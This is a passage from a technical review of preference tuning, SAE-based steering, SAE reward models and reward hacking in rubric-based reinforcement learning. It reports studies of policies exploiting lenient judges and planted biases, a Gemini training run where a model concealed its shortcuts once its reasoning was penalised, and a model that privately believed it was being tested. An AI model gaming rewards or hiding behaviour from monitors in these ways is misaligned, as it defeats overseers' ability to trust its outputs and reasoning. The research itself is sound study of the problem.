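| Gemma-2-2B, FSRL | 41.95 | 56.10 | 7.05 | 2.58 | 0.98 |
| Gemma-2-9B, starting model | 33.86 | 61.02 | 75.73 | 6.09 | 34.71 |
| Gemma-2-9B, full SimPO | 58.24 | 59.4 | 77.78 | 2.74 | |
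| Gemma-2-9B, FSRL | 43.69 | 62.08 | 0.00 | 2.46 | 0.20 |

For the 9B model, FSRL reached a lower preference loss than full SimPO, but its GSM8K score fell from 75.73 to 0.00 and its AlpacaEval win rate fell from 34.71% to 0.20%. When asked to name actors who had started on Broadway, an FSRL policy ran words together, scattered asterisks through the text and mixed in Asian scripts.

The loss could fall while the writing collapsed because it is calculated from the probabilities the policy assigns to responses already in the dataset, not from responses the policy writes. SimPO has no KL penalty to keep the policy near its starting point, and Ferrao and colleagues suspect that this let the adapter push style features to extreme values. Lowering the learning rate, which usually keeps SimPO training stable, didn't help much.

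The apparent gains on MMLU are hard to trust. Its questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%, and the starting models scored close to that, at 30% and 34%. *DSPA* (Wedgwood, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) reports MMLU scores of 47.9% and 60.0% for other fine-tuned versions of the same two models. The starting models in the FSRL study may therefore have known many of the answers but given them in a format that wasn't marked as correct. If so, FSRL and SimPO may have taught the models the answer format rather than any knowledge. Formatting could also explain part of the zero score on GSM8K, though the AlpacaEval result shows that the damage was real.

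This kind of steering may not always cause the collapse. An earlier FSRL adapter for the 2B model reached nearly the same loss, 2.60, and still scored 44.05% on GSM8K. It used a different SAE, let feature activations become negative, and changed about 360 features per token. The researchers replaced that SAE because its features had no published labels, which they needed to interpret what the adapter was doing.

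### What the adapter learned to change

Because the features were labelled, Ferrao and colleagues could examine how the adapter lowered the loss. They had a language model sort the features by their labels, with categories including "alignment" (such as ethics, honesty and refusal) and "style" (such as punctuation, lists and code formatting). The adapter increased the style share of active features by 155% in the 2B model and 256% in the 9B model, and reduced the alignment share by 44% and 54%.

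A feature can be active without affecting the loss, so the researchers also switched off the adapter's adjustments to each group in turn.

| Adjustments switched off | 2B: features | 2B: loss | 9B: features | 9B: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.58 | 0 | 2.46 |
| Alignment | 11,143 | 2.63 | 2,920 | 2.67 |
| Style | 15,391 | 5.12 | 1,889 | 3.21 |
| Both | 26,534 | 5.45 | 4,807 | 4.10 |

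For the 2B model, removing the style adjustments increased the loss about 37 times as much per feature as removing the alignment adjustments. For the 9B model, the ratio was nearly 6 in the paper's main text but 4.8 in its appendix. But when one of the researchers checked a sample, only a little over half of the features sorted as alignment belonged there. Even if every wrongly sorted feature had no effect, the ratios would still be about 22 and 3.

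The 2B adapter lowered the loss mainly through style. Removing the style adjustments eliminates 58% of its improvement, compared with 21% for the 9B adapter. Even without either group, the 9B adapter keeps about 55% of its improvement, so much of what it does falls outside both groups.

Labels are a poor guide to what the other features do. In the 2B model, the adapter raised a feature labelled as legal terminology more than any other when the user asked about Broadway actors, the names of US states or music from the 1920s. None of the answers was about law. The researchers think the adapter used this feature and a few others to impose a rigid format on every answer.

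The researchers then trained new adapters that couldn't change the style features. TruthfulQA scores rose from 56.10 to 60.13 for the 2B model and from 62.08 to 62.80 for the 9B model. The 9B model recovered to 18.57 on GSM8K and 5.57% on AlpacaEval, still far below the starting model's 75.73 and 34.71%. Its preference loss was 2.62, lower than full SimPO's 2.74, so the adapter had lowered the loss in another way without making the model write well.

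Ferrao and colleagues present FSRL as a way to diagnose preference tuning rather than a competitor to it. The diagnosis is useful only if the adapter and ordinary fine-tuning learn similar things from the same data. This is doubtful for the 9B model, because the fully trained version still solved 78% of the mathematics problems and the steered version solved none. The experiment shows that these preference pairs reward style when a model can change only its SAE features at one layer, but ordinary SimPO training may rely on style much less.

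### Steering without training

Wedgwood and colleagues use preference pairs to choose which features to change, but don't train an adapter or alter the policy's parameters. Their method, DSPA, uses one SAE at an early layer to read the prompt and another at a later layer to steer the response.

Before steering, DSPA builds a table that links each prompt feature $i$ to each response feature $j$:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} g_i(x_k)\,\big[\tilde\rho_j(x_k,y_k^+) - \tilde\rho_j(x_k,y_k^-)\big].$$

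Here $g_i(x_k)$ is 1 if feature $i$ is unusually active in prompt $x_k$ and 0 otherwise. The term $\tilde\rho_j$ is the share of a response's tokens on which feature $j$ is active. It is computed for both the preferred response $y^+$ and the rejected response $y^-$. Suppose a programming feature is unusually active in 10% of prompts. If a filler-phrase feature is active on average on 6% of tokens in the preferred responses to those prompts and 10% in the rejected ones, the entry for this pair is 0.1 × (0.06 − 0.10) = −0.004.

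For a new prompt, DSPA takes the 32 most active prompt features, adds up their rows in the table and picks the 16 response features with the lowest totals. While the model writes, DSPA weakens any of those 16 that are active on the current token by subtracting 20% of the strongest feature's activation on that token, stopping at zero. If the strongest feature has an activation of 10 and the filler feature has 3, the filler feature drops to 1.

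The researchers fine-tuned three models on responses from Anthropic-HH, then tested DSPA on them. The static SAE baseline changes the same features for every prompt, and representation engineering adds a single unlabeled direction. GPT-4o judged the responses on MT-Bench, and a Llama 3 model judged those on AlpacaEval.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B: MT-Bench | AlpacaEval | Gemma-2-9B: MT-Bench | AlpacaEval | Qwen3-8B: MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
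|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 3.91 | 17.54 | 4.39 | 21.12 | 4.12 | 13.47 |
| Prompting | 3.84 | 15.28 | 4.60 | 22.51 | 3.88 | 11.74 |
| Static SAE steering | 3.49 | 9.33 | 4.33 | 13.56 | 3.24 | 8.58 |
| Representation engineering | 4.32 | 16.94 | 4.36 | 18.88 | 4.48 | 12.95 |
| DPO | 4.36 | 15.82 | 5.05 | 17.39 | 5.52 | 24.60 |
| DSPA | 4.39 | 19.30 | 5.02 | 20.00 | 4.86 | 17.83 |

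DSPA improved on the starting model in five of the six comparisons, and MMLU scores barely changed. Static SAE steering made every score worse, so choosing features to suit the prompt was essential.

On the two Gemma models, DSPA looks as good as DPO or better, but DPO lowered those models' AlpacaEval scores. Wedgwood and colleagues tuned DPO only lightly and acknowledge that it might do better with more tuning. On Qwen3-8B, DPO improved both scores and beat DSPA by a wide margin. The starting models were also weak enough to leave plenty of room for improvement.

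DSPA is more attractive when data or computing power is scarce. With 250 preference pairs, it scored 4.82 on MT-Bench for Gemma-2-9B, compared with 4.10 for DPO. It beat DPO on both benchmarks for all three models, although RAHF-SCIT, a fine-tuning method that needs more computing power, had the highest AlpacaEval scores. With the full dataset, DPO took nearly 12 hours on four chips for Qwen3-8B, while building DSPA's table took about a fifteenth of that time on one chip. These comparisons leave out the computing power needed for the SAEs, which DSPA uses at two layers. For the Gemma models, the researchers also fine-tuned the SAEs on Anthropic-HH, which helped considerably for the 9B model.

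An auditor can record every feature that DSPA changes at every token. The researchers examined the 50 features in Gemma-2-9B that the table most strongly marks for weakening. GPT-5-mini classified 34 of them as managing the conversation, for example through filler phrases or polite openings, and only 5 as concerning the content. In a random sample of 50 features, the counts were 15 and 18. Only one of the original 50 was directly about safety. It covered illegal or harmful activities and ranked second.

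As with FSRL, the preference data mostly taught the model how to express its answers. However, DSPA changed few features for formatting, and its answers on AlpacaEval were slightly shorter than those of the starting Gemma models. The method also favours features related to expression. Polite phrases can occur in answers to almost any prompt, so differences in how often they appear add up across the table, while a feature about chemistry affects few prompts. Nobody has systematically checked GPT-5-mini's labels.

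SAE features can also constrain ordinary preference tuning. FPO, a variant of DPO presented at ICML in 2025, trains the policy's own parameters but penalizes differences between its SAE features and those of a reference model, rather than changes in token probabilities. The policy's new behaviour is still stored in its parameters, so an auditor can't read it from a list of adjustments, as they can with FSRL or DSPA.

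### Building a reward from SAE features

SAE features can also serve as the $f_k$ in a weighted sum. Zhang and colleagues do this in a reward model called SARM. They cut a Llama 3 model off at its middle layer, attach the encoder of an SAE and compute the reward from the last token of the response:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} w_i z_i.$$

Here $z_i$ is the activation of SAE feature $i$, and $w_i$ is its weight. A response's reward depends only on its final token, so the researchers trained the SAE only on the last tokens of sentences, where the model's activity seems to summarise what came before. They then fitted the weights to Skywork's 80,000 preference comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss. Unlike ArmoRM, SARM needs no separate ratings for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty.

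The table shows accuracy on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench. The overall score averages six categories, three of which are shown here. "Ties" covers questions with several equally good answers.

| Reward model | Parameters | Overall | Factuality | Safety | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 7.5 billion | 66.5 | 65.7 | 82.2 | 66.3 |
| Skywork, built on Llama | 7.5 billion | 71.8 | 69.7 | 94.2 | 71.7 |
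| GPT-4.1 as the judge | not disclosed | 72.3 | 82.9 | 87.3 | 85.4 |
| SARM with an untrained encoder | 4.3 billion | 68.4 | 65.7 | 88.9 | 64.9 |
| SARM | 4.3 billion | 73.6 | 68.5 | 91.3 | 79.6 |

SARM had the highest overall score of the reward models compared, including one with 70 billion parameters. About 70% of its lead over Skywork's model comes from the ties category, and it scored slightly lower than that model on factuality and safety. SARM also outscored a version of the same size and structure with an untrained encoder, so the SAE's features seem to help. Two smaller SARMs scored 62.5 and 64.2, below every other open model in the comparison.

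The researchers also edited the reward model by finding the feature most closely associated with safe responses and multiplying its weight by a constant. Rewards rose for the preferred responses to safety questions and barely changed for everything else. But the tests cover only the reward model's scores, so they don't show whether a policy trained with the edited reward would be safer, or how helpful a policy trained with SARM would be.

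SARM is harder to interpret than its formula suggests. The largest version has about 65,000 features, of which 192 can be active for any one response. Reading every label would take almost 1,100 hours at one minute each. An auditor who trusted the labels would also miss that the feature labeled "ethical considerations" rewards a polite closing line.

Training could make the labels less reliable too. Zhang and colleagues froze the encoder but kept training the language model's layers beneath it. Those layers could learn to activate a favored feature whenever that helped predict the preferred response, whatever the feature originally meant. The researchers wrote their labels after this training, so the descriptions aren't outdated, but a feature may no longer have a single meaning. SparseRM, a reward model presented at AAAI 2026, reduces this risk by training only a small scoring layer on top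 of directions from an SAE.

### How much weight can these tools bear?

Google DeepMind and Anthropic have become less ambitious about this kind of decomposition. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it had moved from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to solving practical problems directly (Smith et al., *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, 2025). Anthropic's team reported a similar change on 3 December 2026 (Lindsey, *Interpretability team priorities update*, 2026). It used to aim at fully understanding neural networks by breaking them down into interpretable components, but now focuses more on work that it expects to affect AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

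Anthropic still considers it urgent to look inside models. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who monitor only its text could miss more. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's internal activity directly. Anthropic's researchers have also built tools that translate this activity into sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which a language model writes a description of an activation and a second model tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The two models are trained to make the rebuilt activation accurate, much as an SAE's encoder and decoder are.

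The description replaces the list of features, so nobody has to label them afterwards. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't mention this in its output. They are more useful to an auditor than to a designer, though, because a paragraph has no weight to raise or lower. They could also be misleading, since the training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward true or readable descriptions.

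## How do readable features become proxies that training exploits?

Giving a feature a readable name doesn't stop a policy from exploiting it. A policy can write things that the judge wrongly credits, or meet the listed criteria while getting worse in ways the list leaves out. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, by Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) at Scale AI, documents both problems in models trained to answer medical and scientific questions. Training with a more accurate judge greatly reduced the first problem. But on 78.4% of medical prompts, language models that didn't see the rubric still preferred the original model's answer to the trained model's.

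### What happens to a quality the reward leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses rewards that cover only some of what people care about. It describes the world by $L$ attributes, each with a minimum, and assumes that more of any attribute is better. Resources are limited, so once the system reaches the limit, it can raise one attribute only by lowering another. The reward rises with every attribute it includes, but it includes fewer than $L$, and the system optimises it as far as possible.

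Their first theorem is that if this process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the system could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to increase a rewarded attribute. That would raise the reward, so the system could not have finished optimising.

Suppose a policy has ten units of effort to divide between completeness, $a$, and accuracy, $b$. The true value of its answer is $\sqrt{a} + \sqrt{b}$, but the reward depends only on completeness.

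| Completeness ($a$) | Accuracy ($b$) | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

A policy that starts in the first row and moves down the table improves until it reaches an even split, then gets worse, even though its reward keeps rising. Gao and colleagues' gold scores also rose and then fell. The reward in this example measures completeness perfectly, so neither noise nor a faulty judge causes the decline.

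The early improvement occurs because the policy starts with too little completeness, so a unit of effort adds more value there than in accuracy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove more generally that small increases in the reward also increase the true value if the reward covers the attributes where extra resources currently add the most value and the system doesn't waste resources. An incomplete reward can therefore look sound after a short training run.

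Adding features helps, even if the list never becomes complete. Suppose the true value has a third term, $\sqrt{c}$, for relevance. Optimising for completeness alone still gives a true value of 3.16. Rewarding completeness and accuracy gives 4.47, and rewarding all three gives 5.48. When only completeness and accuracy are rewarded, relevance falls to zero, but the policy still achieves 82% of the maximum.

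The loss in this example is limited because accuracy can't fall below zero. The second theorem covers attributes that can fall much further. It requires, roughly, that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, as tends to happen with diminishing returns. Under that condition, if an omitted attribute can fall far enough, optimising any incomplete reward eventually pushes the true value below any given level.

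Language models don't fit these assumptions exactly. A policy may make its answers both more complete and more accurate, at least early in training, and a KL penalty stops it from optimising the reward fully. Longer answers aren't always better, either. The theorems show that every incomplete list of features carries a risk, but they can't be used to predict how large the loss will be for a particular rubric. They also assume that the reward measures its features correctly, but a judge often measures them wrongly.

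### When the judge credits criteria that an answer doesn't meet

Mahmoud and colleagues separated the judge's errors from the rubric's omissions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 scientific ones. Every prompt had its own weighted rubric. One judge supplied the reward during training, and a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 later scored the same answers with the same rubrics, so any gap between the two scores comes from the judges.

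The researchers used a weak training judge, GPT-4o-mini, and a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-4o-mini was also the judge in Gunjal and colleagues' medical experiments, so its errors also affect how those results should be interpreted.

To track how much of the policy's progress was false, they defined an exploitation rate. Every 25 training steps, they looked at the criteria that the training judge now credited but had not credited at the previous check:

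$$E = \frac{\sum_{c} w_c\, r_c}{\sum_{c} w_c}.$$

Both sums run over the newly credited criteria for all the prompts. The weight of criterion $c$ is $w_c$, and $r_c$ is 1 if all three panel members say the answer doesn't meet it and 0 otherwise. Suppose the judge newly credits four criteria with weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, and all three panel members say the answer doesn't meet the first but accept the others. The exploitation rate is then 4/10, or 40%. A criterion doesn't count as exploited if any panel member says the answer meets it, which is meant to make the measure conservative.

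| Training judge | Subject | Criteria wrongly credited before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 10.3% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 19.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 4.8% | stayed at 15–21% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 5.5% | stayed at 19–28% |

One judge wrongly credited about one medical criterion in ten before training, but by the end nearly two-thirds of its new credits were wrong. A designer who checks a judge only on the original model's answers can therefore badly underestimate how often it will reward the wrong thing.

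The exploitation rate can rise because the policy is making fewer genuine improvements, even if it isn't getting better at fooling the judge. Suppose the judge makes 30 new errors between checks, all with equal weights. If the policy makes 45 genuine improvements, the rate is 40%. If genuine improvements later fall to 20, the rate rises to 60% with the same number of errors.

The scores are stronger evidence. The medical score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising until the end of training, while the panel's rose from 0.25 to 0.38 and then slipped to 0.36. On HealthBench, the policy trained with the weak judge similarly improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. It lost about a fifth of its gain, although the paper's text says a quarter. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 and stayed close to that score.

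Exploitation was no lower with larger policies. When the researchers trained models with 14 and 32 billion parameters against GPT-4o-mini, the medical exploitation rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

Some of the apparent errors in the strong judge's remaining 15–28% may be the panel's mistakes. On a separate set of answers labeled by medical and scientific experts, the strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with the experts about as often as the panel members did. The weak judge agreed with the experts less than GPT-OSS-120B or any panel member did, so the contrast between the two training judges doesn't depend on trusting the panel completely.

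### How the judges went wrong

A language model sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria from the four main runs by the reason for the mistake. In 36.0% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer satisfied only some of them. In 34.6%, the judge inferred something the answer never stated. In the remaining 29.4%, the answer covered the right topic or a related idea but not the specific claim.

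Suppose a criterion requires an answer to name a drug's main side effect and explain how to treat it. A lenient judge might credit an answer that only names the side effect, or one that recommends "careful monitoring". Neither answer would help a patient who needs the treatment.

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions were nearly the same for both judges and changed little during training. Splitting compound criteria into separate items might therefore help with both weaker and stronger judges, though the study didn't test this.

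Running three frontier models at every check is expensive, so the researchers also looked for a warning sign in the policy's own probabilities. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sampled ten answers, and measured how much less probable the policy found those answers once they removed the rubric:

$$\Delta^{(t)} = \text{average}\big[\ell^{\text{prompt}}(o) - \ell^{\text{cond}}(o)\big].$$

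Each $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token of a sampled answer $o$, without the rubric in the first term and with it in the second. $\Delta$ is normally negative, and it approaches zero as the policy learns to write rubric-following answers unprompted. Within each run, the correlation between $\Delta$ and the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97, and they peaked within 100 training steps of each other. With a weak judge, the judge's own score did not indicate when to stop training, as the peak in $\Delta$ did.

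The original model was already good at following a rubric that it could see. The panel gave it 0.75 when its prompt included the medical criteria, about twice the highest score that the weak judge's policy reached without them. But the warning sign, $\Delta$, measures progress towards rubric-following answers, so a designer can't use it to detect that the rubric itself is leading the policy in the wrong direction.

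### When a correctly applied rubric rewards worse answers

The researchers tested for that problem by comparing the original model with the final medical policy from the strong judge's run. The three panel models judged 500 pairs of answers twice, once with the rubrics and once without. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't. In 70% of the cases where both comparisons had a clear winner, the panel preferred the trained policy with the rubrics and the original model without them.

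The judges also rated several qualities from 1 to 7 without using the rubrics.

| Quality | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Only completeness improved. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, and the number of false claims grew with it. The strong judge roughly halved the decline in overall quality in medicine and reduced it by about four-fifths in science, but its science policy still won only 37.6% of its comparisons with the original model.

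The instructions for these comparisons probably affected the result. The judges were supposed to pay special attention to factual correctness, score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer, and rate conciseness separately. They had no rubric for the individual prompt, but these general criteria counted against exactly the kind of answer that training had produced. Most patients would probably agree with the criteria, but different instructions might have given a smaller figure than 78.4%, and no people took part in the comparison.

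Mahmoud and colleagues think the problem lies in what the rubrics reward. They had a language model classify 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style. Specific facts alone made up 49.4%. Only 8.6% went to avoiding errors or other undesirable content, including 3.6% for factual correctness. Rubric writers can list the facts an answer should contain much more easily than all the ways it could mislead someone.

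Suppose a medical rubric has 100 points, with 4 of them for containing no false statements. The policy can add a paragraph that has a 50% chance of earning 6 points and a 50% chance of containing an error. If everything so far is correct, the paragraph gains 3 points on average and loses 2, so adding it raises the expected score by 1 point. If the answer already contains an error, the 4 points are already lost, so adding the paragraph raises the expected score by the full 3 points. A yes/no criterion for accuracy therefore discourages new errors least when the answer is already unreliable.

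The training results fit this account. The weighted share of presence criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for avoiding undesirable content fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers rose most, from 25.6% to 60.4%. Adding a stock warning to see a doctor takes much less medical knowledge than making a correct diagnosis. The FSRL adapter similarly lowered its preference loss largely through style.

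For a given prompt, when the policy's answers met more of the presence criteria at some point in training, they also tended to be longer and contain more false claims. But the share of claims that were false had almost no correlation with meeting those criteria, so errors seem to have increased mainly because the answers made more claims.

All of this evidence is correlational. The researchers trained each configuration only once and didn't test whether a more balanced rubric would prevent the decline. The effects were milder on HealthBench prompts, where the policy's overall rating fell by only 0.24 points. HealthBench's rubrics give 22.5% of their weight to avoiding undesirable content, but the policy hadn't trained on those rubrics, so their balance can't explain the smaller drop. The difference must come from the prompts or from how the policy answered them.

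### How soon does a policy find a flaw?

In an ordinary training run, researchers can't say exactly when hacking begins, because the judge has many biases and nobody knows the true quality of each answer. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a test environment called CHERRL, in which they plant a bias and watch the policy find it. The reward is

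$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{unbiased}} + \alpha\, b_{\text{target}}.$$

$J_{\text{unbiased}}$ is an ordinary judge's rubric score. A second judge sets $b_{\text{target}}$ to 1 if the answer contains the planted feature and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha$ is normally 0.5. The bonus therefore rewards a readable feature that is unrelated to quality, and its weight is known. If rubric scores run from 0 to 1, an answer that scores 0.6 and contains the feature gets a higher reward than a perfect answer without it.

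The researchers planted four biases, one at a time, favoring specific words, phrases that bless the user, a rigid format, and praise for one's own answer. They trained Qwen3-4B with each bias on two datasets, VerInstruct for following instructions and HealthBench for medicine. The policy learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight settings. The exceptions were blessings on VerInstruct and the format on HealthBench, perhaps because the model rarely produced them there, which left training little to reinforce.

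They considered hacking to have started once the biased reward had diverged from the ordinary score and the shortcut had become common among high-scoring answers. The odds ratio in the table covers the first 60 steps, before any hacking began. It is the odds that a successful answer contains the planted feature, divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one does.

| Dataset | Planted preference | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began |
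|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Specific words | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| VerInstruct | Specific words | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 0.86 | 301 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

On both datasets, the policy found a bias sooner when the planted feature was more common in successful answers. This is probably because training initially reinforces whatever good answers contain, including features that don't improve them. Self-praise was more common in poor answers, so learning the task initially discouraged it. Six runs are too few to establish a general rule, but the policy found the biases in the same order when the researchers changed the size of the bonus.

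This is a problem for designers who choose features because they correlate with quality in existing data. Length and detail often do, and the table suggests that a policy may learn to exploit those features sooner than ones unrelated to quality. The self-praise results also show that short tests can mislead, since a designer who stopped checking after 400 steps would have concluded that the policy had not learned to exploit that bias.

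Shortcuts that were harder to produce seemed to spread more slowly afterwards. When the researchers asked Qwen3-4B directly for each feature, it succeeded at least 95% of the time for words, blessings and self-praise, but only 66% of the time for the format. The format also spread much more slowly, taking about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of high-scoring answers regardless of the bonus size. A more capable policy might therefore exploit the same flaw faster, though Wang and colleagues didn't test one.

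The damage varied with the planted bias. Without one, medical training raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. The score still rose with a bias towards words (44.4) or blessings (43.2), but fell to 36.1 with a bias towards self-praise. On IFBench, a test of instruction following, all three hacked policies did worse than the original model. Yet the self-praising VerInstruct policy scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, compared with 8.5 for the policy trained without a planted bias. The researchers suspect that the benchmark's judge has some of the same biases, in which case hacking could raise a general win rate and be mistaken for progress.

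They also tested whether a language model agent that didn't know what they had planted could date the hacking from the training logs. The best version compared early and late answers, and its estimates were off by an average of 20 steps. Monitors that examined the logs one step at a time missed the hacking in three of the six runs. A single blessing looks harmless, and the problem becomes obvious only when most answers contain one.

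### Penalising the sign instead of the behaviour

Negative weights can also fail if the policy can hide what the judge looks for. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google penalized a model for taking shortcuts and accidentally applied the penalty to its written reasoning, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the measurements from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small, and Google didn't use it for any production model.

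During training, terms associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone monitoring only the terms in the reasoning would have mistakenly thought the penalty was working.

Suppose the 26% increase applies to the number of shortcuts, so that the model took, say, 100 at the start and 126 at the end. It would then have taken about 11 silently at the start and 46 at the end. The number it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80, so much of the 61% drop in vocabulary must have come from the model saying less about each shortcut or describing it in other words.

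A larger penalty wouldn't have solved this. Suppose a shortcut earns 5 points more than an honest attempt, and the model loses $p$ points for mentioning it. Taking the shortcut openly then earns $5 - p$ points more than honesty, while taking it silently earns the full 5. Raising $p$ above 5 makes the open shortcut worse than honesty, but the silent one still earns the most. Only a penalty for taking the shortcut, whether or not the model mentions it, can change that.

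In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the reward, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start, which is good evidence that the penalty suppressed the mentions. The quoted comparison covers only the mentions, so the 26% increase in signs of hacking could have another cause. Dragan and Popa cite the episode as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

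The same thing can happen with any feature that measures a behaviour by its outward signs. Gaebler and colleagues, for example, first graded sycophancy by looking for praising language. A penalty on overconfidence has the same weakness if the judge accepts a stock caveat at the end of an answer.

### Do learned reward models hold up any better?

Training can also exploit learned reward models, as Gao and colleagues showed. To find out which kind of reward is more exploitable, researchers would have to optimise policies equally against each and measure quality independently. Neither the Scale AI study nor CHERRL includes a policy trained against a learned reward model.

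Go and colleagues' best-of-N experiments come closest to comparing feature-based and learned rewards under equal optimization pressure, because choosing the best of N answers moves the policy by practically the same KL divergence whichever reward is used. The feature-based rewards tracked the gold score better than learned reward models built from the same network and comparisons. But even choosing the best of 256 answers gives a divergence of only about 4.5, and selection can't gradually train a new behavior into a policy, as hundreds of steps of reinforcement learning can. In CHERRL, the policies took more than 450 steps to start producing self-praise.

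Kim and Seo used reinforcement learning with the same number of steps for every reward, but the comparison was uneven because their formula had access to reference answers. In the PARED experiment, the policy exploited a frozen weight on length, but there was no learned reward model for comparison.

Theory doesn't settle the question either. A learned reward model reads the whole answer, so it can respond to qualities that no designer thought to list. In the earlier example with ten units of effort, a learned reward might give completeness three times the weight it deserves but weight accuracy correctly. The policy then spends 9 units on completeness and 1 on accuracy, for a true value of 4.00, compared with 3.16 when the reward omits accuracy. But a learned reward can also favour something worthless. If it weights completeness and accuracy correctly but gives flattery the same weight, the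 policy spends a third of its effort on flattery and the true value is 3.65. Whether that is better or worse than the result with a rubric depends on what the rubric leaves out.

A clearer test would be to train the same policy on the same prompts, once against a rubric and once against a learned reward model, and have people who had seen neither reward compare the answers at equal KL divergence. Training would also need to run long enough for exploits that develop slowly, such as self-praise, to appear.

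Even if the two kinds of reward were equally exploitable, the rubric's faults would be easier to anticipate. The Scale AI researchers found the imbalance in the medical rubrics by classifying criteria that existed before training, so a designer could have done the same and expected longer answers. To find a similar imbalance in a learned reward model, the designer would first have to work out what the model rewards.

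## What reduces the exploitation, and what does that cost?

A more accurate judge leaves a policy fewer errors to exploit, and refitting the weights during training can keep the policy from over-optimizing one feature. Researchers have also improved the criteria, changed the rule that combines them, and hidden some of them at random during training. These repairs generally produce better policies than the original rubrics do, but none has stopped exploitation completely. In one medical study, a policy trained on the repaired reward still gave less appropriate answers than the untrained model. The repairs also add expense, take experts' time or make the reward harder to read, and a rubric that changes during training is the hardest to audit.

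### Criteria that separate excellent answers from good ones

Training makes high-reward responses more common, so a reward's mistakes about the best responses do the most damage. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, show this with a simple model. They place the starting policy's responses on a scale of true quality from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and assume that the rewards cover the same range evenly. After training with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the policy's win rate against the starting policy is

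$$\frac{\int_0^1 q(u)\,e^{u/\beta}\,du}{\int_0^1 e^{u/\beta}\,du},$$

where $q(u)$ is the true quality of a response with reward $u$. The exponential gives the highest rewards by far the most influence. With $\beta = 0.1$, a perfect reward gives a win rate of 90%. A reward that reverses the order of the worst half of responses still gives about 90%, but one that reverses the best half gives only 60%. The model assumes that equally good responses get equal rewards, so it doesn't cover features like length that can vary independently of quality.

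A rubric written from the prompt alone often can't separate two strong answers, because both meet nearly every criterion. Zhang and colleagues therefore give GPT-4.1 the current rubric and the two highest-scoring answers, and ask it for criteria that tell them apart. They rescore all the answers with the new rubric and repeat. In one example, two answers correctly diagnosed a dangerous blood clot behind the eye, and both scored 18 out of 20. The refined rubric also required urgent imaging and a mention of other nerves the clot might affect. One answer then scored 25 out of 27 and the other scored 22.

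The researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base on 5,000 medical prompts with several rewards, including learned reward models. GPT-4.1 judged the results against Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model.

| Reward used in training | Win rate | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Learned, from the starting policy's responses | 26.8% | 0.304 |
| Learned, from Gemini 2.5 Pro's responses | 22.4% | 0.280 |
| Learned, from both | 30.7% | 0.303 |
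| Rubric written from the prompt alone | 21.7% | 0.300 |
| Rubric refined on one pair of strong answers | 26.5% | 0.316 |
| Rubric refined on four varied pairs of strong answers | 34.4% | 0.351 |

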